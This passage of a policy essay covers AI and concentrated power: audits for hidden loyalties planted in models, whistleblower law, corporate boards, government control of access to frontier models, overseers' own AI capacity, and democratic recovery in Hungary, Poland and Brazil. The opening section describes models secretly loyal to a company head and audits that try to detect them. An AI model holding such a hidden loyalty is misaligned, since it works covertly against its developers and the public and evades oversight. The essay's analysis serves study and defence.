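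These three successes are encouraging evidence for deep access, but so small a sample is also consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. The teams also knew there was something to find, and nobody had tampered with the training data to mislead them. In a later Anthropic experiment, an AI investigator working alone identified the planted aim in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. None of these experiments involved a chief executive who could delete records, so real audits may be less reliable.

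An imperfect audit can still be useful, but flagged models should be investigated further, and passing shouldn't be enough to put a model in charge of an army. Suppose 20 models out of 1,000 have a hidden loyalty, and an audit catches 75% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 64 models, only 15 of which have a hidden loyalty, and the other five disloyal models would pass.

The current agreements also address a slightly different danger. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a model loyal to the head of the company might be doing what its developer intended. To detect such a model, evaluators would need permission to investigate executives' instructions and to compare the models insiders use with those the public gets.

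### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people who could notice such instructions, and companies have powerful ways to keep them quiet. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help to him and others, because those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks these employees feared weren't illegal yet.

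At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the company investigated the matter itself and hasn't published the evidence.

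The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would give employees a way to have someone else judge such a dispute. It would work like this:

1. A current or former employee or an independent contractor reasonably believes that the company has an AI security vulnerability, has broken a federal law on AI, or has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.
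2. She reports it to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress.
3. If the company punishes her for this, she complains to the Department of Labor.
4. If the department makes no final decision within 180 days, she can take the company to a federal district court.
5. If she wins, she can get her job back, with back pay and damages.

The route to court stops a hostile administration from burying a case by ignoring it. But the Labor Department could still reject the complaint in a hurried decision on day 179, as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out. The bill also doesn't list reporters or outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, so it might not protect an employee like Balesni, whose dispute concerned conversations with safety organisations. Nor might it protect someone who reports a lawful but alarming plan to use AI for political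 influence.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, and senators blocked several others that week, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

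California already protects some AI whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. The law's specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An accountant who noticed that half the company's computing power was going to a secret project probably wouldn't qualify.

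### Boards, trusts and special shares

The Accord relies on board committees to act on what auditors find. Directors have the legal power to dismiss an executive, but using it has proved difficult.

OpenAI's board had the power to remove the chief executive in November 2023, when a non-profit controlled the company and most directors held no shares in it. The board removed Sam Altman, but reversed the decision because staff threatened to leave. It had also struggled to get information. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove Altman, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

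The non-profit later kept its control of OpenAI because outsiders also had legal authority. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended this control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Since a reorganisation that October, a foundation has owned about a quarter of the company and appointed its directors. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

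Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a majority of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has not yet overruled Anthropic's executives in a public dispute, so it's hard to know how strong a check the trust is.

Companies can also give up special legal forms quietly. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to balance profit against a public purpose. It dropped that status in 2024, and few people noticed until CNBC reported it more than a year later. At Meta, special shares instead strengthen the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by giving him about 60% of the votes even though he owns a much smaller share of the company. Proposals to give every share one vote have therefore failed year after year, even when most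 other shareholders backed them.

A board that can resist its chief executive may still give in to a president whose government decides where the company can sell its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after a scandal over his personal relationships raised security concerns. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate him, but had done so by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to bring him back. The directors may also have wanted to reassure investors, since Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value.

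### When oversight strengthens the president

Nvidia's case supports a serious objection to almost everything in this section. An administration that can inspect AI companies, license their models and punish them can also make them serve the president. Closer oversight might then produce the kind of alliance between government and companies that outsiders find hardest to contest.

The June 2026 export controls illustrate the danger. The Trump administration used them to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Officials may have had good security reasons, but they could take a product away from the public and give it back within weeks, while Anthropic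 was still fighting the Department of War in court over the company's limits on military AI.

Secrecy makes such power harder to challenge. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House discussed rules for advanced models with the leading developers but kept them private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy, is also led by people with other powers over the companies, including Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI firms, and Emil Michael, who led the Department of War's negotiations with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring says the Accord's regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. An administration could use that legal uncertainty to favour companies that cooperate with it.

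The risk that a president could abuse oversight of AI companies is a better reason to separate the right to information from the power to give orders than to leave the companies alone. An executive who reserved an unreleased model for himself would benefit from weak oversight just as much as a president would benefit from unlimited oversight. Requiring a company to tell the public, state attorneys general and committees of both parties who can use its strongest models gives a president very little new power, while letting one official approve or withdraw those models gives the president a great deal.

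Some emergencies will require an order to withdraw a model. Legislators could list the permitted grounds, make officials publish their reasons as far as security allows, and have the order expire within days unless a court extends it. The company should be able to appeal without losing its other government contracts. These limits would sometimes delay a justified order, and a court would need enough technical help to judge it in time. Spreading oversight across states and several federal bodies would also make it harder for a well-meaning administration to act quickly.

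## Giving courts, legislatures and other overseers AI of their own

In *AGI and the division of powers within government*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen imagined an AI that could judge policies, plan election campaigns and handle foreign affairs better than people can. If it were expensive, or if the law restricted it for national security reasons, somebody would have to decide who in government could use it. Cowen asked, but did not answer, whether a president could claim the AI as a kind of weapon and veto other people's access. He also left open whether Britain's opposition party would have equal access, and whether someone there could start a small party just to get access.

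Countervailing capability means that oversight institutions have their own AI tools, computing power and expertise. An overseer that can't analyse as much as the body it oversees, or as fast, has to take that body's word for what happened. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales and surveillance. Suppose one subpoena produces two million pages. Twelve lawyers reading a page every two minutes, eight hours each working day, would need nearly three years to finish, which is longer than the two-year term of a Congress. AI could read the pages in a day, but the committee may have to rent it from the company it is investigating.

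### Who got the strongest models in 2026

AI that finds software flaws helps people both defend and attack networks. Limiting its release makes misuse harder, but it also gives some people exclusive access.

In April Anthropic declined to release its most capable model, Mythos Preview, and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners (Stanger, 2026, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*). Anthropic made this decision alone. The group later grew to about 200 organisations, including the American government (Outlook Business, *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*). The White House budget office was soon preparing to let Cabinet departments use the model (The Straits Times, *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*).

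On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it shut out every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given no specific details of their concern. It believed they were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which it said had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

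Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access Anthropic had offered it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories (Lau and colleagues). In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called these organizations "certain trusted partners" (Engadget, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, said, "No one knows how these companies are picked" (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*).

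That month the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to American organisations the White House had vetted. OpenAI agreed, though it had not planned any restriction. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask about its access policy (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

OpenAI has since chosen recipients through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security users. In August it added a second tier with a more powerful model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In September some Daybreak participants received GPT-6 Astra before the public did (TechRadar, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Organisations can now apply through the programme for OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released in November.

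Choosing organisations that defend important networks is a sensible way to keep hackers out, but it is likely to exclude courts and opposition parties because they don't run systems such as power grids. Yet hackers working for a government may want their email more than a bank's. Developers and officials could reduce this problem by counting courts, parties, newspapers and electoral commissions as targets that need defending.

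Overseers also limit their own access to AI. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), US Senate staff can use three chatbots but no AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. The sergeant at arms, who runs the chamber's cybersecurity, decides which tools are allowed. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told NPR that the sergeant at arms would get the blame if something went wrong, and so has a reason to say no. A separate office decides for the House, which has approved tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for various uses. Neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the requirements for approval (FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*).

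The caution has some basis, since an agent that can open files can also send them elsewhere. A committee could avoid much of the risk by running agents on separate machines that hold only the documents under investigation.

### What a few months' lag costs

Researchers often measure AI by the longest task it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, an overseer whose AI is *L* months behind the leader's can complete tasks at most 2^(−*L*/4) times as long as the leader's longest.

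| Lag | Share of the leader's task length | If the leader can do a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 20 hours |
| 6.5 months | About 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 5 hours |
| 24 months | 1/64 | Under 40 minutes |

The most capable AI that an overseer can get without anyone's permission is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that these models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. So an overseer using open models could handle tasks about half as long as the leader's in general, and about a third as long in cybersecurity. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI measures the lag with combined benchmark scores, not task length.

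The real lag may also be longer, because a company can use a model internally for months before outsiders can test it. Three extra months would reduce the overseer's share in cybersecurity from a third to about a fifth.

Overseers who review past decisions can wait for open models to improve. An auditor examining last year's benefit decisions, for example, can use open models at least as good as whatever the ministry had at the time. But an electoral commission under attack on polling day has only the tools it has already installed.

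### When one side has more copies

An overseer could have the same model as the government and still be overwhelmed. Suppose the government runs 100,000 copies and the audit office runs 100. If each government copy makes and records one decision an hour, together they make 2.4 million a day. If checking a decision takes as long as making it, the audit office can check 2,400 a day and would need 1,000 days to check one day's decisions.

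Sampling solves part of this problem. If 1% of the decisions are unlawful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and the audit office's 100 copies could check that many in three hours. But suppose the government has singled out 50 opposition organisers among the 2.4 million people. The office could check decisions for 24 hours and have only a 5% chance of finding any of them. To catch rare, deliberate abuse, the office needs a tip from an employee or a complaint from a victim, and complete records that the government can't edit.

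Sampling doesn't help when two sides compete directly. A hundred AI copies searching a party's network for flaws to repair would probably miss some that 100,000 attacking copies could find. In court, the side with more copies can file more and longer arguments, which would add to the backlogs that already delay cases.

### Experts who work for the legislature

Overseers could narrow these gaps in several ways, and most of them still depend on somebody else.

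| Route | Cost | Dependence on suppliers | Security risk | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical office for the legislature | Millions of dollars a year | Low for advice, higher for testing new models | Staff could leak secrets | US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 |
| Public computing | Tens of millions for a pilot, tens of billions for a national system | A few firms still supply the chips | Thieves gain another target | Switzerland's Alps supercomputer |
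| Guaranteed access to restricted models | Licences and secure facilities | Very high | Every new user could leak or misuse the model | Partial: outside safety testers |
| Open-weight models | Free to download, but hardware and staff cost money | Low after downloading | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Apertus, a Swiss public model |
| Competition law and interoperability | Enforcement, often over many years | Lower if real rivals exist | Data could leak in transfer | Keeping a phone number when changing network |

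The US Congress created its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. By then OTA had produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the American Institute of Physics.

The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes two cases that show what the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was for. In 1980 Congress considered making manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace bombs. The manufacturers said the markers would be costly and useless. OTA found that the markers could help investigators but raised real doubts about their safety and cost. Congress dropped the idea, as the manufacturers wanted, but without relying on their word. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use more lie detector tests to find officials who leaked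 secrets. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but couldn't reliably show whether lying had caused it, and Congress temporarily blocked the expansion.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, later took over some of this work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up a larger science office (Sargent, 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). Some people would rather build on GAO's work than revive OTA. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes lingering doubts, particularly among conservatives, about whether OTA's model worked and about its political baggage.

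On 29 October 2026 five House members, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to revive Congress's technology office, after earlier attempts in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, a board of lawmakers from both parties would approve major studies. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and get an answer within 14 days, which would make the office useful to the opposition. The board would also publish an annual report from the director on how many requests from each party the office had completed.

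The bill doesn't specify any funding, but the most recent request was for $6 million (FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent about eight times as much on lobbying last year, according to figures in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, although much of that money went to subjects other than AI. The office would be well worth $6 million. Its main weakness is that a majority can abolish it, as one did in 1995.

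Courts and state governments need experts too. A proposal in Asterisk would create a federally funded network of experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help judges, state regulators and state attorneys general on equal terms. But the president can now dismiss the commission's members, so it would be safer to base the network at the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

### Computing and access

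An expert also needs computers to run the models. Congress's 2026 spending package included $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). If an advanced chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $30 million pays for about 1,400 chips for a year, while Google has the equivalent of about five million.

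In a much larger proposal, Stanger wants public libraries, union branches and other local institutions to run small AI systems under charters that expire unless the community renews them. She estimates that the first 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each, and that a full national system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. She says such practices already work in Taiwan, but her main example there is a panel of 447 citizens who met online to discuss internet scams. The panel is good evidence for public deliberation, but it provides little evidence about whether a library can run an AI service.

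Switzerland offers a closer precedent. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on the country's public Alps supercomputer. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, but no company can withdraw or secretly change it.

For restricted models, legislators could give overseers a right of access. Britain's funding rules for opposition parties answer part of Cowen's question. Since 1975 these parties have received public money for their parliamentary work if they won at least two seats, or one seat and more than 150,000 votes. A law could set a similar threshold for access to AI, so that founding a tiny party wouldn't be enough to qualify. It could also forbid a government to use any model that the courts, the auditors and the main opposition parties can't use. An emergency order like the one in June would then have to cut off everyone in the state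 or no one, which would discourage a government from suspending a model just to get ahead of its critics.

Equal access would create more opportunities for leaks, as Cowen pointed out, and would let the supplier see what overseers ask its models. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to detect misuse. That is reasonable for most customers, but a committee investigating Anthropic would be giving the company a month of its questions. Overseers therefore need to run these models on machines the supplier can't read. Stanger cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a consumer service that already keeps users' data private while letting outsiders verify what software its servers run.

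Open models avoid this problem and cost little, so every overseer should probably keep one ready as insurance. But the best open model for cybersecurity in October came from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and a court would need to test it for hidden loyalties. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) warns that criminals can also download open models and remove the safeguards, so both overseers and criminals benefit when open models lag less behind the best closed ones.

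Competition law can make it easier to leave a supplier. Stanger argues that people should be able to take their history with an AI to a rival, much as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and bans switching charges from January 2027. A legislature that could move its work in a week would have less to fear from a supplier's threats. But such laws can take years to enforce. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and the court didn't order remedies until September 2025.

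### One project or several

The case for having a single AI project, despite the danger of exclusive access, depends on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can, then improved it so quickly that nobody could catch up. The project's governing board would decide whose instructions the AI followed, and could end up ruling the world without anyone having planned it.

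If that might happen, Forethought would prefer the project to belong to a coalition of democratic governments. A company's AI would probably answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders, and Forethought expects the company's government would step in anyway, but in haste and without allies. In a coalition, the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, because people would be better able to design a permanent one later. Each country's weighted share of the votes would be fixed, so that no country could outvote the rest by rapidly creating digital citizens. Forethought holds these views weakly and says other considerations could outweigh them.

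The protection would depend heavily on how votes are weighted. Suppose five governments each have a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, independently of one another, and a majority of votes controls the project. With equal votes, the chance that authoritarian governments would gain control is about 0.9%, though this is probably too low because backsliding tends to spread across countries. But Forethought wants weighted votes, partly to make the plan acceptable to the United States. If the United States had more than half of the votes, the chance would be 10%, the same as if it ran the project alone.

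Stanger thinks democracies would lose by centralising, because an authoritarian state is already organised to concentrate power and faces no political consequences for it at home, but it can't copy a plural system without losing control. Naam similarly argues for competing companies, whose AI systems would check one another. Asterisk also favours erring towards dispersed authority while the technology is young.

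Competition between developers has its own dangers. Having several projects gives thieves more targets, and each developer has a reason to cut back on safety work to keep up with the others. Competition also doesn't guarantee that overseers will get the AI they need, since Senate staff still had only chatbots in 2026, when the United States had several leading developers.

The disagreement is largely about whether a lead in AI would become permanent. If a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody could close it, competition would end with a single winner anyway, and it would be better to have agreed on rules for that project in advance. If followers stay only months behind, as Epoch AI's figures suggest they have so far, merging the projects would remove rivals that now limit one another. For now, several projects look better for keeping power contestable, but a lag that kept growing would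 be a reason to reconsider.

### Dividing authority on constitutional lines

Somebody has to decide who may use the strongest AI systems, whether there is one project or several. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing authority over AI as a constitution divides authority over a state. They argue that legislators keep treating AI as something older, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and often notice concentrated power only after it has changed institutions. They would instead treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They reason that systems which screen job applicants, approve loans and select what people read now have effects that only organisations used to have. They don't claim that these systems are persons or conscious.

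The framework covers five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people can know), narrative, authoritative and physical. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues map how each kind moves among the four actors and propose spreading authority across many bodies and levels of government that can check one another.

In June one department ordered the suspension of Mythos 5, decided which organisations could have the model back and negotiated the conditions with Anthropic. Clear legal grounds and a right of appeal would limit the department's power to order a suspension. A constitutional division of powers would go further, because Congress, rather than the department, would decide which overseers must keep access.

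Calling AI an actor could also make power harder to contest. Citizens can sue a company or vote out a minister, but they can't sue or vote out a model, and an executive might blame one to avoid responsibility. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves complain that company law doesn't make clear who is responsible when AI in effect makes the decisions. Any law based on their framework should therefore name a person or organisation responsible for each system.

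Courts can check presidents partly because judges have their own legal authority and don't need the president's permission to rule. An AI system that belongs to a company or a ministry has no such independence, so adding it to the balance of powers as a fourth actor may only give its owner more power. The framework is more useful for identifying who holds power over AI than for deciding who should. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit it to liberal democracies with market economies, because federalism and checks and balances require a government structure that can distribute power.

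## Designing and testing safeguards that survive a hostile government

A constitution can divide authority among many bodies and still leave them all relying on one person's good faith. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system keeps partly working after some of its components fail, as an airliner can land after losing an engine. A safeguard has this property if it still partly works when some of the bodies it relies on stop doing their jobs or turn hostile.

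President Biden's executive order on AI relied on federal agencies to collect reports and build expertise, and President Trump revoked it in the first week of his second term, as Asterisk points out. If Congress had put the same duties in a statute, Trump would have needed another vote in Congress to remove them. A statute is much weaker protection against a party that controls both the presidency and the legislature.

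Legislators can also let several parties enforce the same duty. If a regulator, state attorneys general and the people harmed can all sue, a president who dismisses the regulator stops only one of them.

Deadlines can move a decision away from a body that refuses to make it. The American whistleblower bill, for example, lets an employee go to court if the Labor Department stalls. Germany adopted a similar rule for appointments to its Constitutional Court in December 2024. Each house of parliament elects half of the court's judges by a two-thirds majority, so a party with just over a third of the votes in one house could keep seats empty. Under the new rules, the other house can fill a seat if the first takes too long.

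Budgets also need a default, such as giving courts and auditors last year's money plus inflation whenever the legislature fails to agree on a new amount. Removing a safeguard should be slow and public. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between, so voters can replace a majority that is trying to dismantle a safeguard.

### When several checks share one weakness

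Suppose three checks could each stop an unlawful order, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Now add a 10% chance of one event that disables all three, such as the failure of a common AI supplier or the capture of the body that appoints their members. The chance that nothing stops the order becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%

which is 13 times as high. A fourth check of the same quality would reduce it only to 10.1%, because the shared event would disable that one too. Halving the chance of the shared event would reduce it to 5.8%.

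This problem is easy to miss if you look at the checks one at a time. Each now fails 28% of the time, and multiplying the three rates would put the chance of total failure at only 2.2%.

The calculation assumes that any one check is enough, but often a reporter has to expose the abuse, a court has to rule against it and the police have to enforce the ruling. If each step fails 20% of the time, the whole chain works only 51% of the time, and every extra step makes it less reliable. Adding more bodies therefore strengthens a safeguard only if each can act without the others' permission.

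### How Orbán captured Hungary's institutions and still lost

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution by itself. The Princeton professor Kim Lane Scheppele describes what followed in an interview with Gultasli, *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled it with allies. It gave the chief prosecutor a nine-year term and the head of the court a 12-year one. It also passed almost 50 laws that only a two-thirds majority could change, including some on routine matters such as welfare. Most ordinary judges stayed independent, but court presidents loyal to Fidesz could choose who heard each case.

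Hungary's government had ruled under states of emergency since 2020. In February 2026 it ordered courts by decree to drop lawsuits that municipalities had brought against a state tax, according to Realtid's *Ungerns nya regering står inför krav på rättsreformer*.

The international observers' *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (ODIHR, 2026) reports that Fidesz used public money and offices to help its campaign for Hungary's April 2026 election, and that public television was biased towards the party. It also reports that election commission members chosen by the ruling parties regularly voted as a bloc, and that the authorities redrew more than a third of the constituencies in 2024 without an independent body. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) adds that pro-government outlets made up over 80% of the traditional media.

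Yet Orbán lost to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, a former member of Fidesz. Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats. The voting and counting were run well, and observers approved of the voting in 99% of the polling stations they visited. Candidates could campaign freely. When prosecutors tried to charge Magyar with a minor crime, the European Parliament, of which he was a member, refused to lift his immunity.

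The defeat has several plausible explanations. Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, emphasises money. The European Union began suspending funds to Hungary at the end of 2022, which slowed the economy and left Orbán with less to give his supporters. Voters who had tolerated corruption while they were getting richer became less forgiving. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, emphasises Magyar's campaign in the countryside, where he sometimes visited six or eight villages a day. Rural constituencies had fewer voters per seat, and people who came to his rallies could see how many of their neighbours also wanted change.

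Most of the opposition also united behind Magyar, so Orbán's own election rules worked against him. Hungary gives a party extra votes on its national list when its candidates win constituencies by large margins, as the German Marshall Fund's *Magyar Beat Orbán at His Own Electoral Game* explains. Orbán had expected Fidesz to remain the largest party and benefit from the rule. *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh 2026) concludes that regimes like his can be more vulnerable than they look. We can't tell from one election which of these factors was essential, and a government that had also controlled the count might have survived all of them.

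### Repairing Hungary

Magyar won enough seats to change the constitution, but Orbán's appointees were still in office. The president, Tamás Sulyok, had to sign every law and had three years left in his term. Removing him legally meant going through the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen.

In July parliament passed an amendment that removed Sulyok and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which forced out four of them, including the court's president. It also barred anyone who had served 12 years in parliament from standing at the next election. The vote was 139 to six, and Fidesz boycotted it (Zaikova, *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president*).

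The government had given the public five days to comment. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compares the new retirement age to a change Fidesz made in 2011 to force out senior judges. The EU's Court of Justice found that earlier change unlawful. A Fidesz politician complained in Infostart's *amit a Tisza Párt tett, az objektív mérce szerint nem védhető* (2026) that the retroactive limit bans many of Tisza's opponents from running.

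In *The Post-Populist Dilemma*, Mounk describes Magyar's two options as equally unappetising. If he keeps Orbán's appointees, they can block his reforms, but if he fires them, future governments may treat such purges as normal. Scheppele thinks Magyar may have to break the law, because Orbán wrote it to stop anyone else from governing. She would allow this only where it brings Hungary closer to binding European standards. The Council of Europe's Venice Commission was due to give its opinion on Sulyok's removal at its session on 11 and 12 December, after months of delay (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

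A useful test of such changes is whether they also limit the people who make them. An earlier amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in office in a lifetime, which excludes Orbán but will also apply to Magyar. The 12-year limit on members of parliament barely affects Tisza for now, because the party had never sat in parliament before. Removing one named president doesn't limit Magyar at all. Scheppele also worries that the draft law for a new authority to recover stolen public money did not provide for judicial review.

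Magyar plans to replace the constitution. Under a bill published in December, the governing party would name only 10 of the 40 members of the body that helps prepare the new one (444, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, 2026). Voters would then decide in a referendum, which is valid only if at least half of the 8.1 million voters take part. Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), an article critical of the government, points out that Tisza got 3.3 million votes in April, so a boycott by its opponents could defeat the plan. The turnout rule gives the government a good reason to win over some of those opponents, but it also lets a minority keep Orbán's constitution by staying home.

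### Poland and Brazil

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023 without enough votes to change the constitution. It unlawfully put judges on the Constitutional Tribunal and politicized other judicial appointments. By the time it lost power, about 3,500 judges had been appointed under the new system, according to Scheppele. But many judges continued to rule against the government, the opposition ran most big cities and won the Senate in 2019, and the largest private news channel remained critical. PiS came first in the 2023 election with 35% of the vote, but its opponents together won a majority in parliament.

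The coalition that replaced Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) government in 2023 did not hold the presidency and lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, blocked its court reforms, and another PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, succeeded him in 2025. The justice minister, Adam Bodnar, had proposed keeping judges who had risen through the normal career path, reversing the promotions PiS had given to existing judges, and dismissing those it had brought in from outside. The Venice Commission objected to the dismissals. The government has also refused to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings, which stops them from taking effect. PiS withheld rulings the same way in 2016, and a later government could easily do it again.

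In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro spent years claiming without evidence that the country's voting machines were open to fraud. He never captured the Supreme Court or the electoral court, which runs elections and settles disputes about them. On the day of the 2022 run-off, highway police stopped buses carrying voters in areas that favoured his opponent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and within hours the head of the electoral court ordered the police to stop. Bolsonaro lost by less than two percentage points. The commanders of the army and the air force later testified that he had discussed with them ways to stay in power and that they had refused to help. In 2025, the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

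Brazil had the least to repair, because its courts had kept their independence. Hungary had much more to repair, but its new government had the votes to do it. Scheppele thinks reformers need victories that large, since narrow ones in Poland and Brazil left the winners little room to remove their predecessors' appointees. But such a victory also leaves few people able to stop the reformers if they go too far.

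Countries can recover from a slide into autocracy, but the recovery often doesn't last. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, cites a study of 102 attempts to reverse such a slide between 1900 and 2023, almost 70% of which produced a democracy. But in the last 30 years, 90% of democracies that recovered from autocratic capture began another decline within five years. A decline need not end in dictatorship, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten recoveries failed. The study leaves out countries that never began to recover, so the 70% figure overstates the chances of a country still under an autocrat.

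### What would change with advanced AI

The three countries are a good guide to how governments use appointments, emergency powers and public money against their opponents, and a government with better AI would probably keep using these methods. But none of these leaders had AI that could replace officials or soldiers, so the three countries are a much poorer guide to whether the same checks would work against a government that did.

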